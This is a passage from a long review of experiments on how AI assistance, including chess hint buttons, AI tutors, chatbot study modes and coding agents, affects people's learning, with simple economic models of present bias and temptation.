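The missed games probably explain only part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The rest of the drop, from 49% to 30%, would have to come from learning less per game. This is a rough estimate, since the last games of a long course may teach less than the first.

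The harm came from asking for help on problems that were difficult for the student but within reach. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This is plausible because a student learns little from finding an obvious move and may learn nothing from failing to find one far beyond her ability. But students chose when to ask for help, so this finding is less certain than the comparison between the two groups.

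Having the button reduced learning less for more motivated students, though they still learned less than similar students without it. The researchers' two accounts describe motivation differently. INSEAD Knowledge defines it as the weekly hours students had spent on chess before the study, while Knowledge at Wharton describes it as enjoying chess for its own sake. A teenager with an ambitious coach could spend many hours on chess without enjoying it. Skill did not protect students, and strong players overused the button too.

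Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than club members who did not take part. The button therefore seems to have reduced the benefit of the training without leaving students worse off than if they had stayed away. However, the non-participants weren't randomly chosen and may have been less keen to improve.

### Control or content

The button let students choose when to get help, and it also gave them the solution before they had tried to find it. Either could have caused the harm, and the experiment can't separate the two. A new experiment could separate them by adding a group whose button gave only hints. It could also pair each student who had the button with a partner who saw the best move at the same moments but couldn't choose when, as Bailey and colleagues did with the automatic joystick.

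The button let students see the best move without searching for it, and searching is the part of chess they needed to practise. Students without the button also saw the best move whenever they missed it after an alert, but only after choosing a move of their own, so seeing it was not harmful in itself.

Giving learners control can also lower their performance when no AI is involved. In *Monitoring accuracy and self-regulation when learning to play a chess endgame*, beginners studied an endgame and then selected moves to study again. Some could select any number of moves, and others had to select at least two per exercise. The group with the minimum did better during the learning phase. The minimum probably made them study more, so free choice may have lowered performance only because learners used it to study less.

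Other students kept full control over their use of AI and learned more after receiving advice on how to learn with it. For *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) built an AI assistant for an econometrics course in Chile with about 300 students, who could all use it as they wished. Before the midterm exam, a randomly chosen group received emails encouraging them to use the assistant. More of them did, but their results did not improve. Before the final exam, another randomly chosen group received three emails on how to learn with it, for example by working through problems step by step and asking for practice questions. This group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher and was 12 percentage points more likely to pass the exam.

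A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

Both groups in Chile had the same control over the assistant, so control doesn't have to harm learning. Advice may have helped because many students didn't know how to use the assistant well. It would probably help the chess students less, since they already knew they were using the button too much.

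A tool can also shape how students ask for help without taking the choice away. *HelpCoach* (2026) reports a small experiment with a tool designed to help people ask an AI for specific help while solving problems. Knowledge scores rose by an average of 1.9 points among people who used the tool, compared with 0.3 among those who used a plain version. One participant said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the code and copied the answer.

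These results suggest that getting the solution too early causes most of the harm, and that control over the AI's help matters because it lets people get the solution early and often.

### An AI tutor with and without a wait

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested on-demand help with 334 university students in a Berlin laboratory. The students first read five pages of an economics textbook and took a test to measure how well they learned without help. They then had 25 minutes to study another seven pages before a second test of 25 multiple-choice questions. They could not use the text or the AI during this test, and they earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

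The researchers randomly assigned students to study the text without an AI tutor, with one throughout, or with one available only after ten minutes of reading. The tutor, a chatbot based on GPT-4, looked up relevant passages in the course material before answering.

| | Text alone | Tutor throughout | Tutor after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 112 | 102 | 120 |
| Test score compared with text alone (standard deviations) | – | +0.34 | +0.13 |
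| Average time before the first question to the tutor | – | 5.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Questions asked | – | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Questions per minute of access | – | About 0.24 | About 0.47 |

The gain from full access was statistically significant, but the gain from delayed access was not. Fischer and colleagues had predicted that delayed access would help more, because they expected students with immediate access to rely on the tutor and read too little. When asked after the test, the students also favored reading first, recommending more than 15 minutes on average before using the tutor.

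Full access beat delayed access by 0.21 standard deviations, with a *p*-value of 0.066. If the two arrangements were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 6.6% of such experiments, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. In the abstract, full access "significantly outperforms" delayed access, but the main text's description of the difference as "marginally significant" is more accurate. The result is good evidence that the delay didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

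Students with full access asked few questions at first and more as they went on. Students who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available, then asked fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think the wait made students save up questions they could otherwise have resolved while reading.

A simpler explanation is that the delayed group had the tutor for only 15 of the 25 minutes. If the tutor's benefit were proportional to the time available, a gain of 0.34 with full access would become about 0.20 with delayed access. The measured gain of 0.13 is well within the margin of error of that figure. The wait may therefore have deprived students of some useful help without otherwise disrupting their learning.

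Students with full access asked somewhat more often for summaries, simpler wording or flashcards, and less often for explanations of concepts, although these differences were also only marginally significant. Their questions don't suggest that full access led to deeper study.

Students were poor judges of what had helped them. Both tutor groups were more confident about their results than the text-only group, by about 0.2 standard deviations, although the delayed group had done hardly any better than the text-only group. Only the delayed group enjoyed preparing for the test significantly more than the text-only group. The two tutor groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment, so this doesn't show that waiting for the tutor made studying more enjoyable.

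### Explanations compared with answers

A chess student who pressed the help button got the move she was supposed to find. A student in Berlin who asked the tutor about a difficult paragraph got an explanation, but the tutor couldn't learn the text for her. She still had to remember the explanation and apply it to questions she hadn't seen.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran an experiment in which people could ask an AI for answers or explanations. After three easy fraction problems without help, one group solved 11 more with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the other group worked without AI. GPT-5 had the solution to each problem, so people could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

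| How people used the AI | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Change from the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| No AI available | – | 77% | +1 point |

The AI group solved 71% of the final problems, significantly fewer than the 77% solved by the group without AI. The difference came from the people who had asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the group without AI.

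But people chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than people who never had it. Neither group had used any help, so the people who ignored the AI were probably more able or more willing to try. People who asked for answers may have been less able or less willing from the start, although the groups' scores on the three easy problems were similar. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes this objection to experiments that randomly assign access to AI but let people decide how to use it.

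Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the groups could use ordinary ChatGPT, which could easily have written the essay for them. Even so, students with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without it, and about three-quarters of that gain remained a week later.

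About half of the AI users mainly had it explain things, and a third mainly had it do the writing. Those who sought explanations kept their test gains. Those who delegated the writing produced better essays with the AI, but this advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without help. Students again chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect who chose each use. The overall gain, however, comes from comparing randomly assigned groups, and it shows that even a chatbot able to do the whole task can help people learn when most of them use it to understand the material.

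### Weeks of use and the freedom to stop early

Over the 12-week chess course, students more than doubled their requests for help. The Berlin students had only one 25-minute session, which is too short for such a habit to form. They also took the test right afterwards, so the experiment can't show how much they remembered later.

The fraction experiment took about 15 minutes, so harm can appear without weeks of use. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. If they are right, each request for help makes the next one more tempting. This could explain why the chess students' requests kept rising, although neither experiment tested that explanation.

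The best evidence that time matters comes from the University of Maryland, which tried a tutor much like the one in Berlin for a whole semester. It used GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructors selected. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university wanted to test the tool before offering it to all 40,000 students. The researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses.

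Liu, Sweet and colleagues report results for 2,379 students in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In courses where only some sections had the tutor, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in online activities such as discussions, assignments and quizzes by 0.90. Across all courses, access lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant.

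An AI tutor that gives explanations can therefore do harm when used throughout a course, perhaps because students use it in place of other work. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or test preparation. But if professors graded participation, some of the lower grades may reflect missed work rather than weaker understanding. With only 30 professors, differences in teaching and marking could also have affected the result.

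Long-term use doesn't have to be harmful either. *One Click Away* reports a two-year experiment in 18 Tennessee schools with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach pupils without giving answers. Pupils assigned to it gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics per school year. They used it during existing daily lessons, so they could not easily study less because they had help.

The Berlin students couldn't study less either, because nobody could leave early. A student who understood a page sooner thanks to the tutor could only use the extra time to study more. But chess students could use the button to get through a game and then play fewer games, and people in the fraction experiment had a reason to hurry because they received a fixed payment however many problems they solved.

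Contractor and Reyes's students could finish studying early but had to stay for at least the first 50 minutes of the session. Those with AI studied as long as the others, but spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. This supports the idea that AI help does less harm when people have little to gain from stopping early.

Outside laboratories, people often do stop early. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, an online mathematics course, and concluded that generative AI reduced the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them. The data come from students' ordinary work rather than a randomised experiment, so other changes over the decade could have contributed.

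None of these experiments varied whether students could stop practising while keeping the help the same. A new chess experiment could do this by having everyone practise for a fixed number of hours. If students with the help button still fell as far behind, playing fewer games could not explain the gap.

### Who benefits and who loses

In both main experiments, the effect of AI help seems to depend on students' self-discipline. Motivated chess students lost less from having the help button. In Berlin, students who cared little about avoiding boredom gained 0.50 standard deviations from the tutor, while those who cared more gained almost nothing.

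The Berlin tutor also produced significant gains among students who had done poorly on the first test and among those who seldom procrastinated, but not among the others. The differences between the groups were not themselves significant, so these results don't establish that such students benefit more, and Fischer and colleagues call them merely suggestive. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with better grades tended to gain more, so it remains unclear whether AI tutors help weaker students catch up.

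Self-discipline is unlikely to explain why the two main experiments had opposite results. The chess students had trained at a club for at least a year and wanted to improve, while the Berlin students were paid to study a text they hadn't chosen. The Berlin students would be expected to misuse AI out of lack of interest more than the chess students.

AI help may also weaken self-discipline. In *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), an AI recommended either hints or worked answers to physics students. The strongest third of students later scored lower on a measure of how well they managed their own learning, by 0.48 standard deviations with hints and 0.97 with answers. These estimates rest on about 40 students, and the effects of hints and answers did not differ significantly. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that hints are harmless.

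### How an extra option can do harm

An unused button seems harmless, because a student who doesn't want it can leave it alone. For a consistent planner, someone who sticks to her original judgement of costs and benefits, this is correct. She picks the option with the highest value, and adding another option can't lower the highest value available:

max(old options and the new one) ≥ max(old options)

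The argument fails for someone whose judgement changes when the moment comes. Economists use the term present bias for giving extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive immediately. In the simplest version, a person values a choice at

value now = immediate payoff + β × later payoff

where β is less than 1. For a consistent planner it equals 1. (Both versions here leave out ordinary discounting of the future.)

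Suppose a chess student reaches a difficult position. Searching for the best move takes effort, which counts as a loss of 3 now, and what she learns is worth 5 later. Guessing teaches her nothing and brings a loss of 1 now, because she will probably spoil her position. Pressing the button brings no loss and teaches her nothing. Her β is one half.

| Choice | Payoff now | Payoff later | Value to a consistent planner | Value to her at the board |
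|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | −3 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Guess | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Press the button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She searches if there is no button, because −0.5 is better than −1, but presses the button if there is one, because 0 is better than −0.5. By her own long-term standard, pressing it loses her 2, the value of the search she would otherwise have made. A consistent planner searches with or without the button and loses nothing.

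The day before, the same student would have planned to search, because the effort and the learning were both in the future. She would have given both half weight, making the search worth ½ × (−3 + 5) = 1. Her plan would have been sincere, but it would have changed once the effort became immediate.

The example also fits the finding about problems within reach. With effort set at 3 and β at one half, the button harms the student when the learning is worth more than 4 but less than 6. Below 4, she would guess even without the button, so it does her no harm. A trivial or hopeless position has little to teach her, so she loses little by pressing the button. A more motivated student might value the learning at 7. At the board, the search would then be worth −3 + 3.5 = 0.5 to her, so she would not press the button.

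Someone who knows she is present-biased may want the temptation removed. When the researchers asked the chess students who had the button what kind of training they would choose in future, the largest group, 40%, chose no tips at all. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid temptation. The result is some evidence for that, but the question was hypothetical. Choosing "no tips" would also remove the alerts, so some students may just have preferred to play without interruptions.

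### Temptation from help that nobody uses

In the present-bias example, the button does harm only if the student presses it. In the model in *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026), AI can make someone worse off even if they never use it, because resisting temptation takes effort. The paper distinguishes this from present bias, which can make people put off unpleasant tasks but doesn't cause an unused option to harm them.

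The model concerns a junior researcher who chooses between a short project that pays off immediately and a long one that pays more later. She can do either with AI or without it. AI raises her chance of success while she is inexperienced, but she becomes skilled only by working without it. Her payoff in each period is

current reward − α(τ − current reward)² + discounted later reward

where τ is the largest immediate reward she could expect and α is how hard she finds it to resist. The middle term is the cost of self-control, which rises steeply as she gives up a larger immediate reward.

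Suppose she has a 50% chance of success without AI and a 90% chance with it. Success is worth 1 on the short project and 3, after discounting, on the long one, and α is 1. She does the long project without AI, so her current reward is 0 and her expected later reward is 1.5. If AI isn't available, the best immediate reward she could expect is 0.5, and her payoff is 1.5 − 0.5² = 1.25. If AI is available, the best immediate reward she could expect is 0.9. Her payoff then falls to 1.5 − 0.9² = 0.69, even though her work and prospects are the same, because she has to resist a stronger temptation.

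Fudenberg and Levine describe four ways in which AI can affect learning. In "blowing off", the researcher stays with the long project but delegates it and learns nothing. In "discouragement", she switches to the short project and delegates that. In "reversal", she switches to the short project without using AI, because the temptation to use AI has made the long one too unpleasant. In "encouragement", AI makes staying unskilled less attractive, so she acquires skills she would otherwise have done without. She is still worse off, because AI has lowered the value of her old choice without improving the new one.

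This is a theory, and some of its results depend on exact assumptions. Reversal, for example, disappears if the effort of self-control rises linearly with the reward given up. The model treats all AI alike, so it can't distinguish hints from answers. It does predict that a visible button would make training less pleasant even for students who never pressed it, which researchers could test with the chess platform. Students there reported that the button spoiled their sense of accomplishment, but they had used it heavily, so their reports don't settle whether the prediction is right.

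Fudenberg and Levine suggest training rules or staged access that let people build skills before they use AI. The chess researchers propose a 30-second wait before each hint, or a limit on the number of requests per session. In the present-bias example, a wait works if it makes pressing the button feel worse than a loss of 0.5, because searching is then the better choice even at the board. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, found that people asked for more help when each request cost less.

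The wait in Berlin was different because it came only once, at the start. After ten minutes, students could ask as many questions as they liked without penalty. Asking questions also didn't replace the work of learning the text, so a wait had less harm to prevent. A short delay before each revealed move is therefore still worth testing in chess, even though a long delay before a helpful explanation brought no benefit in Berlin.

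## Study modes and hint-only tutors

Study modes replace the answer with questions and hints, so the student still has to find it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have added such a setting to their general chatbots. In a large school experiment, an ordinary chatbot lowered students' exam scores, but an AI tutor that gave only hints did not. Unlike most users of a study mode, the students with the hint-only tutor couldn't switch to the ordinary chatbot.

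### How the modes work

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's study mode in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, the chatbot may ask what the student already knows, where they got stuck, or which step they would try next. It can also explain a topic in layers, set quiz questions one at a time and comment on the answers. Students turn the mode on by choosing Study from a menu and turn it off by deleting the Study label from the message box. OpenAI acknowledges that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer, so students may not need to turn it off to get one.

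Gemini's equivalent is Guided Learning, which Google (2025) describes as step-by-step, interactive help with complex topics. Users of all ages can choose it in the Gemini app. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is also adding it to Google Classroom, its software for schools, and piloting it in Google Search at some US schools.

Anthropic launched Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025, as BusinessGhana's *OpenAI launches Study Mode in ChatGPT* notes. It too responds with guiding questions. Anthropic first offered it to universities, then opened it to all Claude users in August 2025 as a selectable style.

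### Who can keep a student in study mode

When study mode launched, parents and schools could not lock it on. OpenAI's head of education, Leah Belsky, said the company might explore such controls later. By late 2026 it had introduced some. The table draws on the study mode page and OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

| Who sets study mode | What happens | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|
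| The student | The student selects it in a conversation | Delete the label |
| A parent with a linked account | New chats start in study mode during set hours | Continue an old chat, use a custom version of ChatGPT or a project folder, or unlink the account (which notifies the parent) |
| An administrator of some ChatGPT Edu workspaces | Study mode applies automatically and the menu option disappears | Use a custom version of ChatGPT or a project folder |

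The parental controls also list a setting that starts new chats in study mode at any hour, although according to the study mode page, study hours replace it. Both settings are off by default.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a reminder that directs teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with their homework. It also says that teenagers can set their own study hours. A schedule could help someone with the present bias described in the chess example, because they choose before they are tempted. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from its early evaluation of tools like study mode, but gives no figures.

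Google's school controls determine whether pupils can use Gemini at all, not whether they stay in Guided Learning once they have access. In August 2026, Google made Gemini available to school pupils of all ages. Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that this left schools deciding whether to allow it. In November, Google said it would turn off Gemini and Search by default for school accounts until an administrator enabled them, but it set no date, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (2026).

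### Hints and answers in school mathematics

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of AI help among nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam without AI.

Some classes practised with a GPT-4 interface much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. The prompt for this version also contained the correct solution, common mistakes and teacher-designed hints. The remaining classes practised with only their books and notes.

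| Compared with practising without AI | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 with teacher-designed hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes. If students without AI averaged 30 out of 100 on the exam, a 17% fall would bring the average to about 25.

Many students with ordinary GPT-4 simply asked for the answer, and they did not think they had learned less. The hint version largely avoided the harm. It more than doubled practice scores but didn't raise exam scores, and students who used it overestimated how well they had done. A study mode with the same result would prevent most of the harm but teach students no more than a textbook does.

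Besides withholding answers, the hint version was given the correct solutions, whereas ordinary GPT-4 got the problems wrong about half the time. Some of the difference in exam scores may therefore come from ordinary GPT-4's bad explanations. Models in 2026 make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should make their explanations more useful but also make copying their answers more tempting.

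### Guided Learning in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and its partner Fab AI, reports a clear benefit from Gemini's Guided Learning in a trial of 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned classes to use Guided Learning or not. They asked teachers to include it in half of their weekly mathematics lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours in total.

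Students in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in mathematics, which would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. This estimate includes every student in the assigned classes, however much they used the tool, so it doesn't depend on which students chose to use it. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which is reassuring because Google was testing its own product.

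Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. If that conversion is based on the same 0.258 figure, students typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The gain therefore seems large in years partly because students usually progress slowly. Even so, it is more than three times Khanmigo's gain per school year in Tennessee.

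The trial had no group using ordinary Gemini, so it can't show whether the hints caused the gain. Some of the gain might have come from having access to any AI tutor, or from the teacher training described in the AEA RCT Registry entry.

Google also reports that students used the tool to build understanding, and not just to get answers, in over 90% of conversations. But this was during lessons, and a student working alone on an assignment due the next morning has more reason to look for the answer and nobody nearby to notice.

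### Clicking through hints and avoiding help

In older tutoring software, hints can lead students all the way to the answer. In a typical program, the student solves a problem step by step and can press a button for a series of hints. The first might name the relevant rule, the next explain how to apply it, and the last give the answer to enter. A student in a hurry can keep pressing the button until the last hint appears.

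Researchers use "gaming the system" to mean exploiting a program's features to get through a task without thinking about the material. Rapid guessing is one form. In *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe an example from the 1970s, when some students copied the correct answer from the feedback and ignored the rest. Students who game the system more tend to learn less and get lower grades, but struggling students may also have more reason to do it.

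One earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that software features such as confusing toolbars and abstract hints accounted for up to 56% of the variation in gaming, more than five times as much as student characteristics such as interest in mathematics. A student may click past a hint because it is useless, and in that case a better hint would do more good than a warning.

Zhang and colleagues asked ten university students to think aloud while using a chemistry tutor. They divided the computer logs into 117 clips of eight actions each and judged that 39 involved gaming. During these clips, students often spoke at greater length and were more likely to process information and notice errors, but less likely to plan. They seemed to react to each setback without deciding how to approach the problem.

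This suggests that some students game because they are lost, and that help with planning might work better than blocking the hint button. The evidence is thin, though, because the study had only ten students, and a researcher prompted them to speak whenever they went quiet for more than five seconds. Teenagers doing homework alone may game with much less thought. Longer speech is also a rough measure of mental effort, since it can be a sign of confusion.

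Other students have the opposite problem and don't ask for help when they need it. Aleven and Koedinger's *Limitations of Student Control* (2000) found both habits among students using a geometry tutor. Students often kept trying after repeated errors without asking for a hint, and when they did ask, many went straight to the last hint. A study mode can reduce copying, but it does little for students who never open the chatbot.

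### How much a hint gives away

Even a chatbot that gives hints may reveal too much or step in too soon. In a simulated tutoring experiment by Teo and colleagues, two of the four models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, interrupted on at least 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling models to step in only when truly necessary did not change the overall pattern much.

They then compared the models with 50 people on 30 brain teasers. Half the people saw the student's reasoning a little at a time, as the models did. The table shows how much this group and the models revealed when they helped.

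| What the message revealed | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| The answer without a full explanation | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| Nearly the whole solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| The key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Usually less than that, such as a warning about a wrong approach | About 32% | About 4% |

Models rarely gave the whole solution outright, but they also almost never gave a small hint. People sometimes just told the student that they were on the right track, which the models never did in this comparison.

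When the models had the student's complete reasoning and information about whether the answer was right, they stepped in on 54% of problems instead of 90%, and on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. They also turned a right answer into a wrong one 1.2% of the time, down from 5.4%. A study mode could therefore ask for a full attempt before offering help, but real students might respond differently from the simulated one.

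At its launch, OpenAI described study mode as a set of custom instructions to the model. Teo and colleagues didn't test study mode, and the instruction they used was much simpler, but their results suggest that telling a model to hold back may not be enough if it can't assess how the student is doing.

### Helping students ask for less

Students can also get too much help because they don't say what they want. *HelpCoach* first collected questions from 44 students in a web-programming course. Fewer than a quarter of the questions specified both the topic and the kind of help, such as a hint, an example or a check of the student's work. Students' ratings of how specific they had been had no significant relationship to how specific their questions were. When students asked for a particular kind of help, the chatbot added other kinds about two-thirds of the time.

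HelpCoach gives each question up to three stars for specificity. If a question is too vague, HelpCoach suggests topics and kinds of help that the student can use to rewrite it. Students can skip this step, and the prompts become rarer as their questions improve. The researchers also adjusted the chatbot to follow requests more closely.

The researchers then randomly assigned 40 students to use the chatbot with or without HelpCoach. Both groups had some training in asking for help beforehand.

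| Measure | With HelpCoach | Without | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific questions, first task | 57.3% | 40.5% | Yes |
| Specific questions, second task | 65.4% | 33.9% | Yes |
| Knowledge gained by the end of the session (out of 6) | 1.9 | 1.2 | No |
| Knowledge gained a week later (out of 6) | 1.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Specific questions a week later, without the tool | 43.7% | 32.1% | No |

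The first two rows count only students' first drafts, before the tool's corrections, so they show that students had begun to ask better questions themselves. It is less clear whether the habit lasted. Students reported no more improvement than the comparison group in how they managed their learning.

The difference in what students remembered is encouraging but uncertain. Only 17 of the 20 HelpCoach students and 13 of the 20 others returned after a week, and they were taking the same six-question test for the third time. The researchers also excluded people who had sent the chatbot fewer than three messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about students who avoid help.

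A tool that tells students when to stop and think also takes a decision away from them. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, studied this problem with 18 students who used ChatGPT for programming and academic writing. A browser extension called ChatWise commented on how they were using the chatbot but did not change its replies. The students then sketched designs for better support.

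One tension that emerged was between the system adapting to students and students controlling the system. Learners differ in how much work they want to keep for themselves, so support should adapt, but the system may judge them wrongly. Fan and colleagues argue that students should be able to correct it. The timer in the Rush Hour experiment gave people a simple version of this control. The workshop collected students' experiences and ideas but did not test whether giving them such control would improve their learning.

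### Optional hints and locked hints

An optional study mode may help least with students who would otherwise copy answers, because they may be the ones who leave it. Suppose a third of students switch to ordinary chat. If each of them suffered the 17% loss from the mathematics experiment, the average loss across all students would be about 6%. But the 17% is an average of students who used the chatbot well and students who used it badly. If the third who switch are the ones who would copy answers, they might account for nearly the whole loss, and study mode would prevent very little of it.

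Locking the mode prevents this, but it also restricts students who use direct answers well. A student who has finished a problem may want to check the result, and one who has forgotten a formula gains little from being asked to guess it. The HelpCoach researchers accept direct answers for facts that students mainly need to memorise. Students in Contractor and Reyes's study also learned more with access to an ordinary chatbot.

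Students can still use other chatbots when one is locked to hints. The lock probably works best in a lesson or supervised study period, where a teacher can see what students are using. At home, determined students may switch to another chatbot, while less determined ones may stay with the hints because switching takes some effort.

A study mode that is on by default, with full answers available after the student has made an attempt, could be useful because it would add a small obstacle to copying and still let students check their work. A trial could compare this default with an optional mode and a locked one, record how often students leave, and test everyone later without AI.

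## Programmers and puzzle solvers who choose how much to hand over

Most AI use involves no explicit assistance setting, such as a study mode, so people choose the level of help through what they ask for. Using the same assistant, one programmer may ask for finished code while another asks how a function works. In experiments with programmers and puzzle solvers, people who hand over more of the thinking tend to do worse later without help, but it is much less certain that handing it over causes the worse performance.

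### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps Python programs do several things at once. None had used it before. Anthropic, where the research took place, describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

The participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that runs alongside other functions. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

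| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |
| Average time on the tasks | About 23 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| People who finished both tasks | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |

Shen and Tamkin report a 17% difference in quiz scores, meaning 17 percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is large. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010), so an average AI user would rank at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI.

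The two-minute difference was not significant (*p* = 0.391). Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users had finished significantly faster, but many of those without AI had struggled with ordinary Python syntax. The researchers then gave everyone syntax hints. Much of the time saved in the pilot may therefore have been time spent on syntax, which was unrelated to the new skill.

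The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code, although comparing question types was not part of the original plan. People without AI ran into more errors while working, including ones specific to Trio, and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them to debug. The AI group's weaker debugging matters for safety because people need this skill to catch mistakes in AI-written code.

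Programmers with and without AI enjoyed the tasks, but those without it felt they had learned more. One AI user wrote, "I feel like I got lazy." At least some of these programmers noticed that they were learning less, unlike the Turkish students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4.

### Six ways to use the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 AI users into six patterns.

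| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
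| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People chose the patterns in the table themselves, and their choices may reflect what they already knew, a problem researchers call self-selection. Asking a good conceptual question takes some understanding. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have asked for fixes because they were lost from the start. The table therefore doesn't show that asking for explanations will raise a person's score.

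The groups are also tiny, and the best score comes from two people. The three high-scoring groups averaged about 69%, close to the 67% of people who had no AI. This doesn't show that their way of working prevented the harm, because they were the higher-scoring half of the AI group, while the 67% is an average of everyone without AI. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half of any group with the AI users' average and spread would score about 67%, however its members had worked. A fair comparison would use the higher-scoring half of the people without AI, who must have scored well above 67%.

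Anthropic accepts that the patterns don't establish cause and effect. Researchers would have to assign the styles at random to do that, for example by giving some people an assistant that answers only conceptual questions. The econometrics experiment in Chile came close, since randomly chosen students received advice on how to learn with AI and then scored higher. So style probably matters, but its effect is likely smaller than the differences in the table suggest.

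People who typed out the AI's code by hand, as is often advised, scored about the same as people who pasted it, so extra effort doesn't seem to help if it involves no extra thought.

### Code that an agent wrote

A coding agent can take over more than a chat assistant because it edits the files directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Half worked with an agent. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

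People who used the agent built more accurate games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it started from better code but did not do much better at this task, apparently because they understood their code less. The experiment measured how well people knew one program, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere.

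Chatbot users who knew more about web programming built better games. Beginners who used agents built games as accurate as those of experts who used them, but understood their games less. A teacher or manager who sees only the finished product would therefore find it harder to tell who could repair it.

Self-selection also affects comparisons within the agent group. People who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes by typing their next request. But the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on a test taken beforehand (71% to 60%), and there were only seven of them. Their comprehension average was still below the chatbot group's.

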